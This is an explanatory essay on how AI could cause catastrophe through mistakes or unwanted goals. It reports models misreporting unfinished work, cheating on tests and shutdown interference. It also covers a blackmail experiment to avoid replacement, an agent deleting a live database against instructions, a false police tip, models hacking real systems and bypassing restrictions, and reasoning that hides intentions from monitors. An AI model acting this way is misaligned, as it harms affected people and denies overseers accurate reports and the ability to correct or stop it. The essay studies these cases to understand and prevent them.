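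In March, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

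Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Without waiting for the courts, Pentagon officials planned to have all classified AI work on other companies' models within weeks, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

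Both sides were therefore arguing about reliability. Anthropic feared a weapon that attacks the wrong target, and the Pentagon feared a tool that stops when soldiers need it. Either failure could kill people, but an unwanted attack is more likely to start a larger conflict, because those attacked may retaliate before anyone can explain the mistake. A refusal usually leaves the situation as it was, though in air defence it could let a missile through.

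A single drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier would kill dozens of people, which is terrible but far from a catastrophe in the sense used here. It would become one only if thousands of weapons made the same error or the attack provoked a wider war. Paul Scharre, a writer on military technology, has warned of a "flash war", in which the automated forces of two countries react to each other too fast for their commanders to follow. The comparison with the flash crash is worrying because the traders shared an exchange that could stop them all for five seconds, while countries at war have nothing similar.

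AI can also contribute to a mistaken attack without controlling a weapon. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported in March that US forces were using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran. Scientific American says Claude summarises information for the department but cannot fire a weapon. A person who makes the final decision is a useful check only if they know something the summary doesn't contain. The NORAD officers could look at the radar, but an officer with five minutes and 40 pages of machine-written analysis may have no other source of information. The same article notes that each model fails in its own ways, so users who change supplier in a hurry also lose some of their sense of when to be suspicious.

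### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models could still influence those decisions through the advice leaders receive, so researchers have begun testing what the models recommend.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

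Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game with one.

These were mostly deliberate choices by models that reasoned at length about their opponents. But Payne's simulation also occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act, and only that player knew it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began this way. In one, it had chosen a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the accident turned the campaign into a full attack. The same kind of accident early in a crisis might have turned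 a protest into a show of force, but when a country is already using nuclear weapons, a much smaller error is enough to start a full nuclear war.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

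The models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of answers about escalation, and threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. On average, they used or threatened to use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies.

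Payne's figures are much higher partly because they count whole games. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in roughly a quarter of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting. Payne put the models in a continuing confrontation in which threats usually provoked further escalation, and many of the games had a deadline that made losing final. Neither study shows what a real government's system would do with its own instructions and people who question its advice.

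Jensen and colleagues found that the models often changed their answers, which is their more useful result for anyone worried about mistakes. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. The scenarios have no correct answers, and the researchers did not test people on them, so human experts might be inconsistent too. But a leader who asked such a system once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

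Asking the same question several times would expose some of this. About 78 per cent of the nuclear answers from one model, DeepSeek, came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. But Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model. Repeating the question would reveal little about consistently bad advice, so catching it requires a different check.

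### Four conditions

The accidents and the simulations point to four conditions that together would let one error grow into a catastrophe:

- **Speed:** the error takes effect before anyone can notice it and respond.
- **Reach:** it affects a very large number of people, directly or by setting off other events.
- **Irreversibility:** nobody can undo the damage afterwards.
- **No independent check:** nothing that could stop the action is free of the error itself.

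| Case | Speed | Reach | Could anyone undo it? | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Minutes to decide | Possible nuclear war | No, after a launch | Satellites and radars, which officers consulted directly |
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Minutes to decide | Possible nuclear war | No, after a launch | Petrov's own judgement and ground radar |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Minutes | The US stock market | Largely | The exchange's automatic pause |
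| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | Mostly one company | Mostly not | None that worked in time |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Minutes on each flight | One aircraft at a time | No | A second sensor that the software ignored; pilots who did not know about the software |

The harm in each accident was limited because at least one condition was missing. Knight had no effective check, but its error affected little outside the company. The flash crash reached a whole market, but the exchanges could reverse much of it. Only the two nuclear alarms met all three conditions other than the lack of an effective check, so avoiding a catastrophe depended on the check.

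Even a good check may eventually miss a false alarm if there are enough of them. Suppose that a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year and that an independent check misses one in a thousand. Over 50 years, there is about a 5 per cent chance that at least one gets past the check. If the check instead misses one in ten because the two systems share a model, as the hospital's copies did, at least one is almost certain to get through, though a person or another safeguard might still catch it.

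DeepMind is probably right that few settings meet all four conditions. But people decide whether a setting meets them, for example by keeping missiles ready to launch or giving officers no source of information except the model. In that sense a mistake is never the only cause of a catastrophe, though it can be the only thing that goes wrong on the day, after the arrangement has seemed to work for years.

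A false alarm that started a nuclear war could kill many millions of people without causing human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live in many places and circumstances, so an argument for extinction also has to explain why no group anywhere would survive and recover.

An AI system that helped create mirror life without understanding it would meet the conditions in a different way. The organisms might take months to spread, but they would reproduce, and nobody could recall them. If they spread unnoticed for most of those months, people might have no more chance to stop them than the officers at NORAD would have had to call back a missile.

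## Which scenarios combine the two kinds, or fit neither?

In some published scenarios, an AI system makes a mistake that lets loose a stronger one with aims that nobody intended. In others, the machines are competent enough but the people are not, or a society loses control of its future even though every machine in it does roughly what its owner asked.

### Safety research that looks sound and is not

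A leading proposal for keeping future AI safe is to have AI systems do most of the safety research. The main reason, according to Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is that safety researchers working at human speed will probably run out of time once AI greatly speeds up the work of making AI more capable. Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance, but he describes how it could fail even if the AI systems doing the research have no wish to deceive anyone. People train these systems by judging their work, but a system may tell reviewers what they already believe, cheat in a way they miss, or produce work they don't know how to assess.

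*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (2026), describes how this problem could lead to a catastrophe. In its scenario, each generation of automated researchers gathers evidence on whether its successor is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. People combine the evidence into one estimate of the risk. If the estimate is low, they deploy the successor, which then helps to assess the next system. The automated researchers are honest, but the estimate is badly wrong, so people deploy a dangerous system believing it to be safe.

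The only sure way to learn what a powerful system would do with a chance to cause serious harm is to give it that chance. Researchers therefore have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can learn from the results. People often make such judgements badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until later experiments and a better theory made them abandon the idea. Safety researchers may not get to correct their mistakes in this way, because the event that exposes an error could be the catastrophe.

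Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to contain errors that are harder to spot than human ones, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors will also be unlike anything a person would do. For example, an AI doing research might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

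Even sound studies can produce a bad estimate if they share a weakness, as the hospital's copies of one model did. Suppose engineers initially see a 50 per cent chance that the successor is scheming. Ten studies then clear it. Each study would miss a scheming system half the time and would always clear an honest one. If the studies are independent, a scheming system would pass all ten about once in 1,000 times, so the risk falls to roughly 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a one in ten chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the studies would clear any system. A scheming system would then pass all ten about one time in ten, and the risk is about 9 per cent.

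John Wentworth thinks that bad research of this kind is more likely to lead to disaster than deliberate deception is. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he calls scheming by the first AI systems powerful enough to transform the world "a relatively small slice" of the existential risk. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, expects the opposite, and Wentworth acknowledges in a later comment that the two have not debated this.

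### Models that try to look successful

Some evidence for the first step comes from everyday use. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large tasks whose results were hard to check. The models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. They played down problems in their work, and on very hard tasks they often cheated without making that clear.

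In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran so that users could interrupt it partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model presented the leftover code as a deliberate choice to keep the program compatible with older uses. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

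Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency to try to look successful, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He suspects that it comes from training in which graders could not easily check the work, so work that only looked finished earned almost as much reward as finished work. He describes something like a jumble of habits and excuses, and does not think the models have a hidden plan. Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but the first copy's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer what kind of cheating to look for. Where the problem was worst, countermeasures he designed specifically for it fixed about 80 per cent of one part and half of another.

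He predicts a period he calls "Slopolis", in which very capable systems produce work that looks good but is poor, wherever people find work hard to judge. Safety research would suffer more than most fields.

This is one researcher's experience, on unusually difficult tasks, with models that Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones. Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of comparable difficulty, but he expected it to last much longer on questions where experts disagree. Developers' own tests are consistent with his account. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 per cent. Cheating would matter most in research that nobody knows how to check, and these figures can't show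 how often it happens there, because testers can measure cheating only where they can recognise it.

### Can people check the research?

Carlsmith himself gives the best reply, which is that much safety research is ordinary science, in which people run experiments, make predictions and see whether they come true. People have a good record of judging such work but a poor one on questions they can only think about, such as those in philosophy or futurism, and some safety research is of that type. He plans to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. For instance, if people can grade physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, they can train a model on the easiest level and see whether it also does well on the second, which gives some evidence about how it would do on the third.

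He also expects commercial pressure to help. A company that wants AI to cure cancer or plan a business needs to know whether the work is good, so it has a reason to solve the same problem.

That pressure has limits. If a flawed idea ruins an attempt to make a more capable model, the company loses money and tries again, but it may not get another attempt after a flawed safety assessment. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that people can eventually measure progress in capabilities with plain measures such as revenue, but can judge safety only by fallible opinion. Greenblatt thinks companies might fix the problem only for the kinds of work they sell. The final estimate of risk also has to combine many studies with overlapping weaknesses, and Bowkis and colleagues find no existing method of AI-assisted checking that handles this well. Carlsmith's reply therefore gives good reason for hope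 about individual experiments, but less reason for hope about the decision to deploy.

This route to disaster combines the two kinds. The successor does harm through competence, because it would do more harm if it were better at pursuing its aim. If the AI researchers who cleared it did their honest best, their research failed through incompetence, because better researchers would have noticed the danger. If they were trying to make their work look successful, the label for their part depends on which skill improves. Better scientific judgement would reduce the harm, but more persuasive writing would increase it.

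The outcome would count as an ordinary takeover under Carlsmith's 2021 premises, which do not cover why people believed the system was safe. Some of the probability forecasters assign to takeover may therefore depend on an earlier mistake.

### Capable machines and careless people

In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov (2026) asks whether a moderately intelligent AI could cause a catastrophe in a civilisation that responds badly to new technology. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Most takeover stories pit a brilliant AI against a reasonably competent civilisation, because their writers want to persuade sceptics.

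The evidence is a list of embarrassing incidents at AI companies. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while a model was training. The company had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce the most explicit text it could. The team was asleep and found out only when training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. It began deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer.

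In Kendiukhov's main scenario, AI systems slightly better than human scientists work with human sympathisers on a "supervirus". The work is slow and requires many experiments, and some of it appears in public blog posts. The people who object have no power, and those with power are busy, have come to believe the danger is exaggerated, or are taking part. In smaller examples, a ministry orders a company to turn off its safety filters for the sake of industry, and a company skips a safety technique because it adds 2 per cent to costs.

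These AI systems understand what they are doing and pursue goals that anyone could recognise as bad. The catastrophe is competence-driven, because more able systems would finish the virus sooner. The incompetence is mostly human, and it lowers how able the systems must be, since people who barely resist are much easier to defeat than people who fight back. No fixed level of AI ability can therefore mark where the danger of takeover begins.

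People respond more sensibly in Holden Karnofsky's story *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes. When customer-service systems give false information or insult customers, companies train them to stop, and complaints become rare. Later systems fake data in research papers and steal money from bank accounts. The companies respond in the same way, and incidents fall again, but this time the training has taught the systems to avoid only what people are likely to discover. The systems start to plan further ahead and eventually hold nearly all the power.

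Karnofsky compares AI systems that seem safe to Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean because he hid his doping well. In Karnofsky's story, an employee suggests that the systems may be hiding misbehavior in the same way and asks the company to slow down. A colleague replies that a less cautious competitor would go ahead anyway.

A reliable way to identify a model's aims might save the companies in Karnofsky's scenario, because they react to the problems they can see. But it would do little for the officials in Kendiukhov's scenario, who ignore the warning they already have.

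Karnofsky also describes catastrophes that could happen even if every AI system did what its developers wanted. An authoritarian government might use AI to overpower its rivals and stay in power indefinitely. If the government had developed the systems itself, they would be competent and doing what their developer intended, so the disaster would fit neither kind.

A commenter on Kendiukhov's post objects that AI too weak to improve itself rapidly is unlikely to kill everyone. AI development depends on chip factories, laboratories and a working internet, and a large disaster could wreck these while leaving many people alive. The commenter imagines an internet so full of scams, viruses and faulty code that people return to paper and chip-making mostly stops. Incompetent AI would thus end AI progress before AI became dangerous enough to kill the people who remained.

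This is a good objection to forecasts of extinction, and Kendiukhov concedes that a full takeover may well need AI far beyond human ability. It is weaker against forecasts of a catastrophe that kills millions. A virus spreads by itself once someone releases it, so its makers need the skill to design it but not to run the world afterwards. However, the list of embarrassments is weaker evidence than Kendiukhov suggests. People noticed the reversed reward and the deleted emails quickly and had every reason to fix them. People who are careless with small risks might still respond to a growing number of deaths.

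### Getting what one measures

In the remaining scenarios, it is hard to find a person or machine that makes a clear mistake. *What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes the best known of these scenarios in two parts.

The first part starts from the fact that trial and error works for any goal that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error won't help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because he can't measure that quickly. AI makes people much better at reaching the goals they can measure quickly, so their ability to reach other goals falls further behind.

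Police forces reduce reported crimes, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits, eventually by manipulating customers and regulators. For a while, people notice and choose better measures. As the world grows more complicated, they need AI to design the corrections too, and that AI also optimizes for whatever is easy to measure. People do get richer for some time, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

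More capable systems would make this worse, so by the test of ability it is a matter of competence. But the police chief asked for fewer complaints and got them. No system misunderstood its instructions or picked up a secret aim in training. The unintended result comes from the society as a whole, so checking each system for faults would find none.

The second part does involve systems with aims of their own. Like Hubinger's Pascal type, a system that wanted influence would behave well during training, and it might stay useful and polite for years. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack puts a few automated systems in conditions unlike their training, and they fail. Their failures disrupt other systems, and human institutions break down too. Once people can no longer recover, the systems that seek influence no longer have a reason to cooperate.

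This second part therefore combines the two kinds of catastrophe. The first failures in the chain may come from incompetence alone, as when the hospital model misread an unfamiliar label. The breakdown becomes a permanent loss of control because competent systems with unwanted aims remain afterwards and people can't get rid of them.

### An economy that no longer needs people

Andrew Critch's 2021 "production web" story has a more physical ending than the first half of Christiano's. Companies adopt software that manages staff and negotiates deals, and the most automated companies win because they work faster. They trade more and more with each other in materials, construction, electricity and robot-made goods, until they can carry on without the rest of the economy. Nobody can tell any longer whether the companies are serving people. Eventually they use up or spoil things that people need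 and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and breathable air.

Critch stresses that the outcome does not depend on any one company. If a firm refuses to automate, a competitor takes its customers. Replacing one firm's software with a safer program would change little, so this is a clear case of structural risk.

Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later published a taxonomy that sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible. The production web falls in the first branch, where so many people created the technology that no one is uniquely accountable. Other branches cover makers who did not expect their product to have a large effect, makers who expected the effect to be good, and makers who did not care. Two more cover criminals and states that use AI as a weapon. The same branch can include harms from competence and from incompetence. For example, a product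 might have a larger effect than its makers expected because it worked surprisingly well, or because it failed while running in far more places than they knew.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain why a society might fail to correct its course. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, that need disappears. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, much as some governments funded by oil can ignore theirs. Losses in one area also weaken people in the others. People who lose their incomes have less political influence, and so less chance of passing a law to restore those incomes.

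Gradual loss of control doesn't require any AI system to seek power or misunderstand its job. Chin's uncertainty over whether to rate it "competent" or "variable" is understandable, because the systems do their assigned tasks well but fail to keep people in charge, which nobody assigned them to do.

### Is the loss permanent without power-seeking?

A society that optimises for the wrong metrics is in trouble, but it can still change course. There is a serious argument that the trouble becomes an existential catastrophe only if AI systems also seek power. Changing course could be hard for other reasons, since countries may fear falling behind their rivals, companies may capture their regulators, and people may disagree about whether anything is wrong or lose the skills to manage without AI. But societies already face these obstacles, and it is not clear why they would last for centuries. YouTube,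 for example, first designed its recommendations to maximise clicks and later changed them to learn from human feedback. A system that resisted such changes would be far harder to correct, but if it resisted in order to keep its influence, it would be seeking power.

Christiano accepts much of this. In the comments under his essay, he writes that the mechanism in the second part is the only reason to worry about AI killing everyone. If badly chosen goals were the only problem, he thinks developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by limiting them to actions whose predicted results would look acceptable on video. He also expects the slow decline to be short. If AI progress is very fast, an outright takeover might follow within about a year.

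The argument is convincing when people can see a problem and still have the power to correct it. YouTube's owner could order the change, but the world economy has no owner who could do the same. In Critch's story, the damage to air and water might be irreversible before people agreed that it was happening. In Kulveit's, people would have lost the strikes and taxes they might have used to force a change, and a small group that profited from the new arrangement could block reform without help from a scheming AI.

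Part of the dispute is also about what counts as power-seeking. None of the programs in the production web needs to seek power. But companies that gather resources outgrow those that don't, so the economy as a whole can behave much like a system that seeks power. Christiano's first part contains the same idea, since attempts at reform meet resistance from the combined efforts of millions of systems with simple goals. If that counts as power-seeking, the argument is correct but rules out very little. Otherwise, people could permanently lose control without any single system trying to take it.

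In either case, the machines have to be competent. If the management software worked badly, companies would still need people to run the business, though they might dismiss those people anyway, as Vastum did with its architects.

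## How can one tell a confused AI from one pursuing a goal?

The writer of a scenario decides what goal an AI has, but investigators of a real incident have to infer it from what the AI did, and the same act can have very different causes. In Brennan's *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a military drone shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim or to interpret its camera images. Or it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and all the civilians were bareheaded, and the child was wearing a hat.

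The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Better aim and vision would make a clumsy drone safer, but they would help a drone that targets hats hit more people wearing them. The hat-targeting drone needs new training data that includes bareheaded soldiers and civilians in hats. Engineers who misread the cause could spend a year making the weapon more dangerous, or retrain a sound model and leave a faulty camera in place. They can't identify the cause from one child's death, so they would have to test the drone on a range of targets, with and without hats.

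### Models that interfered with their own shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of easy maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that requesting another problem would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. In some versions of the test, a model resisted up to 97 per cent of the time.

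Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined whether self-preservation explained the models' behavior by building a test similar to Palisade's, mainly for the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted a model as complying only if its very next step was to request the next problem, so even looking around the computer's files was a failure. This standard was stricter than Palisade's, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. The researchers then varied the instructions and the timing, and ran each version 1,000 times.

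| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions add that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

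OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs of each.

Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it disobeyed because it thought it had to finish the task, or at least save its answers, and because it suspected a trick. It considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33 per cent of the disobedient runs without a warning and 89 per cent of those with one. One of the researchers compared it to a player in an escape room who spots the key just as a voice announces that taking it will end the game early. The researchers concluded that the instructions had left the model unsure which of two orders took priority. They considered the experiment better evidence of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, than of a model with its own agenda.

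Palisade accepted much of this. It replied that it had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and that it too thought the models were mainly trying to complete their task. But the wording that ended the behaviour in DeepMind's tests did not end it in every model Palisade tried. Palisade also doubted that one successful wording proves much, because there are so many possible prompts that a determined researcher can find one that removes almost any behaviour, and probably another that produces it. The length of the search therefore matters, and Palisade said it had found the resistance on about its second attempt.

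*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations. It asks whether this supports the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. It also notes that most of the results for twelve of Palisade's models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Both sides therefore think the models had the goal of finishing the maths problems, and DeepMind's team thinks they were also confused about whether shutdown took priority. The test of ability from the grid cases gives two results here, because a model better at judging what its user wanted would have allowed the shutdown, whereas one better at getting round obstacles would have prevented it more often.

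People still disagree about how worrying such a borrowed goal is. If the goal comes from the user's instructions, the user can limit it with further instructions, as DeepMind's team did. A goal that the model learned in training and carried from job to job would be harder to control. Critics of the re-analysis reply that instrumental convergence doesn't require a lasting wish to survive, because a capable model can work out afresh in each task that a shutdown would get in the way. Users can forbid it to resist shutdown, but they can't list every other unwelcome step that might help with a task. DeepMind's results are convincing for this test, but they don't show what happens on longer jobs with more ways to go wrong, and the team warned that resistance could return in a modified version.

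Removing the conflict between orders has not always stopped the behaviour. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email account. The emails revealed that the company planned to replace them and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Most of the models still blackmailed him when they had no explicit goal and the replacement shared their priorities. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted the description of the replacement or reasoned that their removal would hurt the company. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a wish to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

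### Deleted data and a false police tip

Investigators of real incidents rarely have a thousand runs to compare. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he later did. When he asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had panicked.

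Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That limits the agent's access, so it would help whatever the cause was. The agent's talk of panic explains very little, since a language model can produce a plausible human excuse even if it has no information about why it acted. The false statement about restoring the data could have come from ignorance, or from the tendency to look successful that Greenblatt noticed in Claude.

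Summer Yue, Meta's alignment director, had also told her agent to "confirm before acting", according to Krebs on Security, but it deleted her email without waiting. Yue explained that the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense its record of the conversation, and the instruction was lost. If that is right, the agent was not defying the instruction, because it no longer had it. The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting after she sent new messages telling it to stop, though it may not have processed them in time.

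In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described a wider set of cases on real websites, which it said had minimal impact. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping.

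The best-known case in the review fits that explanation less well. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.

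*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the instructions forbade Claude to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out forms, so Claude had no restriction on them to work around. It looks more like a model that treated the form as an exercise and didn't consider that a detective might read the answer. If so, a clear rule against submitting forms would probably have prevented the false tip. Another rule would do less for the persistent cases, because there Claude had already met a restriction and found a way past it.

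### A diagnosis that changed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left them connected. Because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, Anthropic at first thought they were confused and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it withdrew that description and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

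The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve secret data from a fictional company. It published harmful software in a public code library that programmers use worldwide, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that inspect new software, but one system leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database.

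Investigators tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet by showing fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the evidence to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs after only about 1 per cent of its actions. This was a failure of comprehension, but a greater ability to recognise the evidence would not have prevented it, because the model did not use the ability it already had.

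The investigators then restarted the model just before it committed to the plan, and changed what it saw. With stronger signs of a real internet, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, yet it went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs either way. This suggests that a false belief was not the whole problem. Only an outright statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software by its original route, and in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

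When a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task was the last thing the model read, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of runs. When the model had taken three further steps since reading the reminder, it stopped at once in 40 per cent. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity led it to continue.

The company now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model reads evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and "recklessness", in which it keeps working on the task even when that could cause harm. The company found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide. Mythos 5 was therefore pursuing the goal it had been given rather than a secret one, and it was not simply confused, since its confusion never hindered that goal.

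In the same investigation, Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Better information would have changed Opus 4.7's behaviour a great deal but would have had little effect on Mythos 5.

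Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and without some safety filters, to learn what they could do, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Cyber Daily quotes a security researcher who said that a model invented identities and tried to manipulate the real people who review software. AISI had not told the models to avoid such deception, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. AISI's researchers said in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that they were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

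### What each test can miss

Changing the instructions was the most informative step in the shutdown case because it showed what the behaviour depended on. But a model that obeys a clear order may still have reasons to disobey and just give the order more weight. It may also fail too rarely for the tests to catch. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

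Repeating a run helps avoid reading too much into one result. During Anthropic's hacking exercises, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but it usually carried on when investigators restarted it from earlier points. Consistent behaviour still isn't enough to identify the cause, because a fixed misunderstanding can produce it as regularly as a goal can. Separately, how much errors vary between runs may change as models improve.

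Another test is to put an obstacle in the system's way. A malfunctioning system tends to stop or repeat itself, while one that pursues a goal looks for another route. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with the software library. It tried many providers, then looked for a phone number and for money to pay for one, and finally found a provider that the library had not blocked. This is strong evidence that it had a goal, but not that it was malicious or even knew its actions were real. A model that was certain it was in a simulation would have been just as resourceful, much as the agent that followed the wrong bot steered skilfully towards the wrong spheres.

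Investigators can also read the model's reasoning, which is often the quickest way to form a hypothesis. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes a study in which researchers slipped models a hint about the right answer. The hint often changed the answer, but the models mentioned relying on it in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Training a model not to write down bad intentions can teach it to leave them out while still acting on them. Reasoning can also mislead the reader, as when Mythos 5's insistence that it was in a simulation led one of Anthropic's automated monitors to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

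Asking the model directly has similar problems. When investigators asked in the ordinary way, 13 per cent of Mythos 5's answers included an admission that it might be doing real harm. The figure rose to 27 per cent when they described the answer as a private note its operators would not read.

Researchers can examine a model's internals instead of relying on its own account. Anthropic used one tool that translates activations, the numbers a network computes as it works, into paragraphs of English, and another that measures how closely those activations resemble the ones that usually precede a given word. The first can produce made-up details and the second yields only single words, so Anthropic gave the most weight to findings that both tools supported. The results were only weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure than it claimed to be that it was in a simulation. Outsiders without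 access to the model's internals can't use this method.

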